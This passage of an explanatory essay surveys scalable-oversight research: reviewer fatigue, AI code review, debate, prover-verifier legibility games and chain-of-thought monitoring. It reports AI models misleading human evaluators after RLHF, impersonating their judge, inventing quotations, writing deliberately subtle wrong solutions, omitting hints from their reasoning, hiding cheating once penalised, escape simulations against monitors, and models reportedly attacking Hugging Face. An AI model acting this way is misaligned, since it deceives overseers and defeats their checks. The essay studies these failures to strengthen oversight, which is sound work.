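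Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That may be true, but the public still has to rely on METR much as Hardwig's layperson relies on an expert.

### Do reviewers keep the skill to review?

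Even a company that hired enough reviewers would need them to stay good at the job. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to people who supervise AI agents, arguing that long use of AI wears down the abilities that supervision requires.

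Part of the problem is fatigue. Agents keep asking for permission to continue, and after enough requests people approve them without paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on experienced developers who trusted an agent to follow its plan, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. These shortcuts usually work, so developers get little warning before one fails. Companies may also train later models on people's approvals. A tired reviewer who accepts bad code would then be helping to train the next model to write it.

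The loss of skill is harder to demonstrate than fatigue. A 2025 study in Poland found that when doctors did colonoscopies without AI, they detected growths that can turn into cancer in a smaller share of patients after their clinics introduced an AI system to help spot growths than before. The result deserves attention because these were experienced specialists and missing such growths can be fatal. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients after the system arrived could explain some of the fall.

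Anthropic ran a randomised trial, published in 2026, with programmers who were learning an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who could use an AI assistant did worse on a later quiz about the library than those who worked without one. Random assignment makes it less likely that existing differences between the groups explain the result. But the trial tested what people learned in one short session, and programmers who already know a program well may not forget it as easily. The trial is therefore better evidence about how well the next generation of reviewers will learn than about whether today's reviewers are getting worse.

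Neither study measured how well people review AI-written code after a year of relying on AI. A company could find out by slipping known faults into some pull requests and counting how many its reviewers catch. It would need to repeat the test over time and compare heavy AI users with similar colleagues who use AI less.

Some evidence points the other way. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that found no penalty when developers took over code that others had written with AI help. Programmers have also given up skills before without much harm. Few read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and they would get far less done if they had to.

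Programmers have better reason to skip reading a compiler's output than to skip reading AI-written code. A compiler follows the rules of a language, so a programmer who wants to know what her program will do can read the source code. No such rules determine how to carry out an instruction like "make the checkout page faster". Claude has to decide which data to keep in memory and what to do when a payment fails halfway. Those decisions may appear only in the code, so if nobody reads it, nobody at the company has knowingly approved them.

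### Smaller changes, explanations and practice

The simplest remedy is to make each change smaller. A reviewer is more likely to follow 50 lines than 1,000, but pull requests were getting larger at the company that He and colleagues studied. Twenty changes of 50 lines also still add up to 1,000 lines, so splitting a change helps reviewers follow it more than it helps them keep up with the volume. Some work is also hard to split. Sumner decided against porting Bun one part at a time because that would have required temporary code to keep it working during the port.

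Companies could also require whoever submits a change to explain it. This used to be a decent test, because a person who could explain the code had usually understood it. Now Claude can write the explanation too, and Sumner's trouble with the long comments suggests that a fluent defence can be a sign of bad code. It would be better to ask the submitter to predict what the program will do if, for example, two customers pay at the same moment or a file is empty. Unlike with a flood barrier, somebody can often check the prediction in seconds by running the program. As its title suggests, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* supports checking what people understand, and questions like these would be an easy way to begin.

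Regular practice without AI might keep skills alive, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations find ways to preserve them. But practice would reduce output. If AI makes an engineer 1.46 times as productive, spending one day in five without it lowers her weekly output by about 6 per cent. If it makes her four times as productive, which was the median guess in a March 2026 poll of Anthropic's research staff, the loss is 15 per cent. As the tools improve, a company loses more output to each practice day and has more reason to cancel it before a deadline.

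None of this will let people read everything, so companies also have to choose what to leave unread. He and his colleagues advise them to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code people no longer look at. Companies can fix a misplaced button after a customer complains, but a fault in the payment system may cost a lot of money before anyone notices.

### When AI reviews AI

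AI reviewers do find real faults. In the Bun port, one found code that asked another library to close a connection and then immediately freed memory the library still needed. The code had compiled without an error, but the library would have kept using that memory and then tried to free it again. The reviewing copy of Claude saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and Sumner had told it to assume the code was wrong. Withholding the reasoning is a good precaution because it prevents the first copy from persuading the reviewer to accept a mistake.

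Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on old changes to its own code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. That is a useful gain, since human engineers had let all of these bugs through. But the reviewer would have missed the rest, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms it raised.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they tend to miss the same faults. Two reviewers that each miss one fault in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if they always miss the same faults. Sumner's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so their mistakes were probably somewhat related. A model from another company might do better, though it may have learned from much of the same public code.

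An AI reviewer reduces an engineer's dependence on AI if it gives her something she can check, and otherwise just moves that dependence. The warning about the freed memory named a line and described a sequence of events, so an engineer could confirm it by reading a few lines of code or by writing a short program that closes a connection and crashes. She would then have learned something about Bun without having to trust the reviewer. An approval gives her nothing to check. If she merges the change because two copies of Claude found no fault in it, she is trusting one copy to have written the code correctly and two more to have noticed if it hadn't.

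## Debate experiments: can people judge answers they could not produce?

The AI reviewer's warning about freed memory in Bun was useful because an engineer could check it. Debate is a method of scalable oversight that is meant to produce similarly checkable warnings on any subject. One AI system is rewarded for exposing faults in another's answer, and a person who could not have produced the answer decides which system is right.

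### Training on approval makes people easier to fool

The simpler approach is to show people an answer and ask whether they approve. Developers commonly do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether this made the outputs better or only more convincing.

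In one task, 35 people judged a model's answers to two-choice questions about a long passage, with three minutes for each question. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train the model on, so they rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, which was roughly what the students checked.

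Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. The evaluators became worse at their job:

| Task | Source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of answers to similar questions | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | General ratings of chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
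| Programming | The two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first case, people ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than picking between the two answers at random. The trained model invented statistics and kept its arguments consistent, while the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the students relied on tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote.

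The models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators had little time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. More time might have helped the evaluators a lot. But the model rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem.

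Stronger models have since shown the same pattern with an AI judge instead of human judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model to solve maths problems and had a weaker model approve or reject its solutions. The approval rate rose while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge, and did so about 90 per cent of the time when training was 30 per cent complete. A person would probably notice this trick at once, so the experiment is better evidence that a model learns to exploit its judge's weaknesses during training than that people have the same weaknesses as this judge.

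*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post by an Anthropic researcher, argues that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly, although long transcripts take a lot of work. The post appeared before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which specialists needed weeks to understand. Even where the claim still holds, it assumes that reviewers have enough time.

### How a debate works

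Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game with four steps:

1. Two systems see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither profits from helping the other.

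"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The dispute is now about how long the passport office takes, so the judge doesn't have to compare every beach and hotel.

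Code review could work the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one system writing a large change to a program and another claiming that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function, the second disputes a single step that calls a library, and they end up disagreeing only about which version of the library the company has installed. A person can look that up without reading the rest of the change.

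Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, telling the truth should be a system's best way to win. The claim resembles Christiano's view that checking is easier than inventing, but debate also gives the judge an opposing debater who points out what to check. In Wentworth's example, a rival salesman would have told the air-conditioner buyer about the gaps in her house.

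### Narrowing a long argument to one number

A judge can reach the right verdict on a calculation she never carries out. Suppose, for example, that two systems debate how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but one system, the proposer, claims seven. The other, the critic, asks it to split its total between the two halves of the range. If the proposer truthfully gives four for 1 to 8, it must claim three for 9 to 16, where there are only two. The critic picks the half with the false count and asks for another split.

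| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

After four splits the proposer has to claim that 9 is prime, but the judge knows that 9 is 3 × 3. She has only had to add two numbers at each stage and test one number at the end. A range of a trillion numbers would take only about 40 splits. If the proposer had given the true total and split it truthfully, the critic would have had no false half to choose.

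Irving and colleagues generalise this using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can check answers that come with a short proof, which corresponds to the class NP. With many rounds of debate between perfect players, the same judge can reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows reasonably slowly with the size of the question, even if the solution takes an enormous number of steps.

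In a debate, an answer is correct if the proposer has a statement that survives every possible reply, followed by another that survives every reply to that, and so on. These statements and replies form an enormous tree. The judge sees only one path through it, but if both sides choose their best moves, the end of that path shows which side is right. Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate a single move in Go can count the score at the end. "AI Safety via Debate" presents this reasoning as an analogy, because real AI systems don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

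### A false step that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the critic always knew which half was false. Debate can fail when the critic knows that an answer is wrong but can't locate the error. Suppose the proposer claims that the product of two 1,000-digit primes is itself prime. The proposer divides the possible factors, up to the product's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The critic can quickly prove that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factor, so the critic has to guess which range to dispute and will usually guess wrong and lose.

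Here the judge could settle the matter by running the quick test herself, but most questions have no such test. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest system breaks an easy question into steps that nobody can assess, and the honest system loses even though both may know that there is a flaw somewhere in the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in experiments by Barnes in 2020, so the problem isn't purely theoretical.

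*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents one solution, which allows an honest system to win with a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

In prover–estimator debate, the newer method from 2025, the proposer still breaks its claim into smaller ones, but the critic only has to estimate the probability that each is true, not find the false one. The proposer must then choose a claim and say whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the critic could give every range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor. A proposer that doesn't know the factor either can't identify a range where this estimate is clearly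 wrong, so its false argument no longer wins.

The method has a weakness, because a critic can also defeat a true argument by doubting every step a little. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps and the critic gives each a 97 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all hold is under 5 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest proposer only if it can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. An argument from five independent tests, any three of which would be enough, is much more stable. If each test has the same 97 per cent chance of holding, the conclusion is more than 99.9 per cent likely.

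False arguments lose on average whether or not they are stable, so the method errs by rejecting some true arguments. That seems a sensible choice for most plans. A flood plan that works only if a hundred separate things go right is probably a bad plan. A mathematical proof may need every one of its thousands of steps, but Lean can check those. The guarantee still assumes that the question breaks down into pieces people can judge correctly and that training finds strategies close to the best ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

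### Experiments with human judges

Most early experiments used reading questions in which the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see. Short debates didn't help the judges, but in 2023 Michael and colleagues found that longer ones worked better than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In 2024 Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters and weaker judges, and found that training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

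The hidden passage may explain much of these results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves, which suggests that debaters helped partly by finding the relevant lines. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested weaker AI judges on tasks without hidden information, such as maths, coding and logic, and found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

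Consultancy is also easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. An overseer who listens to a single adviser may therefore do worse as the adviser gets better at arguing.

People also have prior opinions about the claims they judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. The correlation between their verdicts and the truth was 0.41 after a debate and 0.20 after a consultancy, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Debate made the sceptics less overconfident, but it was more helpful to people with mainstream views, who presumably needed less help.

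Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent human studies described here, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 participants. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, and made sure that about half the judges started with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read three short rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who instead questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

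The rise is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because the judges began below 50 per cent. A debate that only confused them into guessing would have raised their score by almost 9 points. The percentages fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few judges, the final score of 57.6 per cent is only about one and a half standard errors above guessing. The difference between that score and the consultancy group's 48.8 per cent could also be due to chance.

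Grouping judges and weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate before giving their final answers did not improve it further. A council might therefore benefit from having its members read the arguments and vote privately before anyone speaks.

### When an AI system is the judge

Training may require millions of debates, far too many for people to judge, so AI models would have to do most of the judging. Their record as judges is mixed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

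Elasky and colleagues had one model attempt programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agree or disagree with its solution, and a weaker judge decide whether the solution was correct. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

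Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two cases where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critique. It accepted the critic's opinion as testimony, much as Hardwig's layperson accepts an expert's. The researchers say that five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so the company could also save money by stopping after one.

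Debate may even be the wrong format for a very weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative procedure did 6.3 per cent better with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse with stronger ones. A weak judge may find an agreed answer easier to follow, but two models that agree could be making the same mistake.

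Panels of AI judges have that problem. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs and let panels of seven discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges abandoned a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. When the panel mixed different models with different assigned personalities, outnumbered judges abandoned a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. This somewhat supports having another company's model review AI-written code.

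### Training with a critic

Most of these experiments used debate to judge finished answers. Debate was originally meant for training AI systems, and Kenton and colleagues tried this in 2026 on the maths problems described earlier. They trained one model to play both proposer and critic, while the weaker judge stayed fixed. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes were to accept it, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

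Without a critic, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.63 per cent and then fell as it learned to fool the judge. With one, accuracy peaked at 74.74 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.30 per cent. Researchers often report such results as the share of the gap closed:

share of the gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

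Here the model trained on correct answers takes the place of the expert, so the share of the gap closed is (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67, or about 45 per cent. This share is large for a gain of about 2 points because the gap itself was small. By the same measure, the human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues closed only 28 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, although their gain was almost eight times as large.

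The more useful result is that accuracy didn't collapse. Developers who had the correct answers could stop training when accuracy peaked, but they would want to use debate on tasks where they don't have those answers, so they wouldn't know when the model had started to fool the judge.

In early trials, the critics won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. The limit also stopped critics from explaining subtle errors properly. Telling critics to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because the training rewarded them only for attacking solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations from the solutions they were attacking, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will teach critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.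 The proposer still improved, but the debates contained many false claims that would have misled a person trying to learn mathematics from them.

### When the gap in ability grows

A method that works when the judge is slightly weaker than the debaters may fail when the judge is much weaker. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as this gap grows. They had AI models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight. The games were debate; Mafia, where players try to identify a secret killer among them; a search for malicious code; and a simulation in which a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping.

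The researchers measured general ability using Elo scores from a public ranking of chatbots. In an ordinary contest, a player 400 points behind should win about 1 time in 11. They fitted lines to the results to estimate how well a trusted model could oversee one 400 points stronger. They allowed for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

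| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Malicious code | 10.0% |
| Escape simulation | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by picking a side at random, though it is far higher than the other rates. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. Adding stages makes each gap smaller, but every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 80 per cent of the time succeed together only 51 per cent of the time.

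The estimates come from simple games and from models that the researchers told to behave badly, and nobody ran the full chain of stages, so they are best read as a warning about the direction of the trend. One result does favour debate. On most of the question sets, stronger models were better judges but not much better at winning debates. But developers can't upgrade human judges, such as a city council, every few months as they can an AI judge.

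### What a correct verdict gives the judge

The judge in the prime-counting debate knows that the proposer's answer of seven is wrong, because she has seen that it requires 9 to be prime. But she still can't say how many primes there are between 1 and 16 without counting them or taking the critic's word for it, and she has learned nothing about the numbers from 1 to 8.

Her verdict can therefore be well founded without giving her much understanding. It rests on one checked fact and on her confidence that each side was trying its best to win. If two copies of the same model learned to cooperate, as Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might, the path they showed her would no longer be evidence about the rest of the tree. Trusting the contest is still usually an improvement on trusting a system's answer, because she can examine how the contest works and who gets rewarded for what.

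Carro and colleagues tested whether debate taught people anything more general by having some judges read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same subject. A judge who learned from a debate about American policy that supersonic airliners had existed, for instance, should find it easier to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. These judges were right 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent on the questions they answered beforehand, but the result wasn't reliably better than guessing. The test was also modest, since correcting one belief would be enough to pass it.

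For a council, the difference matters after the vote. If a critic shows that the survey puts the meadow half a metre too low, and the council's engineers confirm this by measuring the meadow, the council can rightly reject the flood plan without anyone understanding the hydraulics. But if the critic finds nothing and the council builds the barrier, the councillors won't have learned from the debate what to do when the harbour company asks to close it an hour later than planned.

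### Plans without an answer key

Researchers could measure accuracy in all these experiments because they already knew the answers. They could not check a plan to protect a city for fifty years this way, because it has no known correct answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning when correctness is ambiguous or a matter of values than in mathematics.

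Irving and colleagues identified another limit in 2018. Two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Much of what matters in a long plan can't be observed at the time of the vote either. If the systems argue about last year's survey, an engineer can measure the meadow, but nobody can yet observe the traffic or rainfall twenty years from now. The judge would have to choose between two forecasts by how convincing they sounded, as Wen's evaluators did.

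Researchers could use old plans to measure how badly judges do at this without waiting twenty years for the answers. They could give two AI systems the documents for a bypass or a sea wall that a town approved in 1995, have them argue for opposite predictions of its effects, and ask planners from another region to pick one. The town's records would show which prediction was right. The plans would have to be obscure, because a system that had read about the results during training could argue with hindsight. Local archives have plenty of such plans.

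## Training models to write reasoning that people can follow

A debate gives the judge a critic but doesn't make the original answer easier to read. Developers could also train a model to write answers that people can check by themselves. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this on school maths problems with models from the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long since overtaken. They wanted solutions to be legible, meaning that a reader can follow them well enough to notice any mistake.

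### Right answers that were hard to check

In one of the problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is he? The team first trained a model with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The model got much better at such problems, but its solutions grew longer as it worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were mostly unintelligible.

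The team gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The contractors could do this reliably with solutions from before the training, but they were slower with later ones and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where people most need to check its work.

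Rewarding a model for approval, as Wen and colleagues did, can make its answers convincing without making them right. A model rewarded only for correctness may give right answers without people being able to tell that they are right.

### A game between a prover and a small verifier

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A large "prover" wrote solutions and a small "verifier" scored how convincing they were. The verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, so it could stand in for a person who is less able than the model. Each round had three steps:

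1. The verifier studied correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers, and learned to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover received an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. It earned a reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that did.
3. The team added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples, then started both models again from their original settings.

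Suppose the verifier gives a solution 3 points when the average for that problem is 1. A helpful prover gets a reward of +2 if the solution is correct and −2 if it is wrong, and a sneaky prover gets the opposite. Any solution that scores no better than average gets −1, so the prover has to be convincing in both roles. The team also tried a reward that put the assigned role ahead of being convincing, but it worked less well. They suspect the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking for mistakes.

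The sneaky solutions became much harder to catch. An early one, for a problem about a lemonade sale, rambled on the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the workings of fate. A later one was about two flatmates painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet. It gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, rounded up to four gallons and put each flatmate's share at $100. The division gives 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. The other steps are sound, and a reader who doesn't redo the division will miss the mistake.

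As the rounds went on, the prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. By the end they could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

The evidence about people and sneaky solutions is weaker. In a pilot, ten contractors got worse at judging these solutions in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected their scores. The team calls the pilot potentially flawed.

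The main test also limited the contractors' time to imitate a gap in ability. Any of them could probably have solved these problems alone in a few minutes, so the result is weak evidence about solutions that people couldn't check however long they had. The verifier's size mattered too. With a verifier ten times smaller, the solutions filled up with empty phrases about "useful concepts", and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The researchers couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause. If the pattern is general, a developer would need a verifier that is neither too close to the prover in ability nor too far behind it, and people may end up too far behind.

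### The legibility tax

Training with the game improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60 per cent for the legible model and 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness.

Whether this is worth accepting depends on what the reader does with the solutions. Suppose she checks 100 from each model and misjudges 10 per cent of the legible ones and 20 per cent of the others. These error rates are invented, but they match the reported ratio of about two to one.

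| | Legible model | Model trained only for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 60 | 80 |
| Correct solutions she accepts | 54 | 64 |
| Wrong solutions she accepts | 4 | 4 |

On these numbers she should choose the less legible model, which gives her ten more correct solutions and no more wrong ones. But the contractors struggled most on problems where the model was unreliable, so she might accept far more than 20 per cent of its wrong solutions. If she accepted 40 per cent, she would let through eight wrong solutions. The extra correct answers might still be worth the extra errors for a homework website, but probably not for a flood barrier.

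Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work. One model solves the problem, and a "translator" rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's final answer, even if it is wrong. A "sneaky" translator argues for wrong answers. The solver got 57.0 per cent of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 per cent. A single model that they trained in a game like the original one got 22.3 per cent right.

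This is a good result for accuracy, but Kim and Lee used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its proof.

The translator's training also requires only its final answer to match the solver's, not its steps, so it could write a sound argument that played no part in finding the answer, much as OpenAI's Lean code and paper gave different arguments for the Navier–Stokes result. This would matter to the council with the flood barrier, though not to someone who only wants to know how old Shawna's father is.

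### Do better models write worse explanations?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar trade-off in 12 openly available models that write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer. The researchers gave small models longer and longer opening portions of this reasoning and measured how often the small models could finish the problem.

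More accurate models tended to be less helpful to the small ones, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate apart from a smaller version of GPT-OSS, ranked first and third. Their reasoning was long and repetitive, while GPT-OSS-120B's was concise. So a strong model can write reasoning that a weaker one can use, at least if its developers will pay for the extra words. The study didn't test human readers, who may find thousands of words of repetition harder to follow than a small model does.

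Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning, so people outside those companies can't read what the models wrote.

### Why written reasoning can help an overseer

Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations, explains why a chain of thought may reveal more than an ordinary explanation. Most leading models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers, in order, before producing each word or word fragment. To use a result from a late layer in an early one, the model has to write something down and read it back.

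A model therefore has to write out some of its reasoning when a hard problem needs many steps in sequence. On easier problems it may still write out its reasoning, but only out of habit. Korbak and colleagues think this habit is less reliable for monitoring, since training could remove it without making the model worse at the task.

The written reasoning of models that cheat on a task has often shown the cheating, in phrases such as "Let's hack". In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*). Written reasoning can provide the kind of information that investigators lacked after the crash of May 2010, if people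 can read it and it includes what determined the model's action.

### Unreadable reasoning and missing reasons

A reward for correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in ordinary English, so the reasoning can become unreadable. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models drifted away from ordinary English. The text could also be clear but leave out what decided the answer, and a monitor that checks only for clear writing would miss this. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes separate measures for legibility and for "coverage", roughly whether the text contains the reasoning that matters.

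Researchers usually test for omissions by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that suggests one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models this way on 498 questions. When the hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. The paper also cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time.

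Young found that training method and model family predicted the results better than model size did. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the three ways Young used to classify the answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 cases. A simple keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so an overseer who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

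*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder for arguments for one answer, and those arguments might then determine its choice. Taking a hint also requires hardly any reasoning, so these tests show little about long problems that force a model to write out its reasoning. The tests are still relevant to oversight, because a bad reason can be very short. A model could write 50 pages of sound hydraulic analysis and never mention that it chose the barrier's motors because its own developer sells them.

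### Why grading the reasoning can make it less useful

If a model writes that it plans to cheat, its developers will be tempted to penalise the sentence. Suppose a programming model writes, "The tests cover only two cases, so I'll handle just those." After a penalty, it could learn to solve the whole problem, or to cheat without writing the sentence. Both avoid the penalty, and cheating may be easier. Either way, the developers would no longer see the plan to cheat in the model's reasoning, and they might conclude that it had stopped cheating.

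The usual precaution is to show only the model's answer, not its reasoning, to the person or program that assigns the reward. Korbak and colleagues warn that training can still put some pressure on the reasoning. Because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, training it to produce agreeable answers may also make its reasoning more agreeable. And if developers read the reasoning to find and fix cheating, then train again, they may select models that cheat without mentioning it.

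Showing the reasoning to the public could have a similar effect, because companies would want it to look safe and not embarrass them. Overseers most need to read the reasoning, but they may make it less informative by doing so. A developer could reduce this problem by training the model to write a legible final explanation without training the reasoning that comes before it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this, partly because training the reasoning directly might teach a model to hide its intentions.

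Korbak and colleagues don't rule out all training on reasoning, which might also make models reason more safely. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding reasoning for how much it tells a reader about the model's own output:

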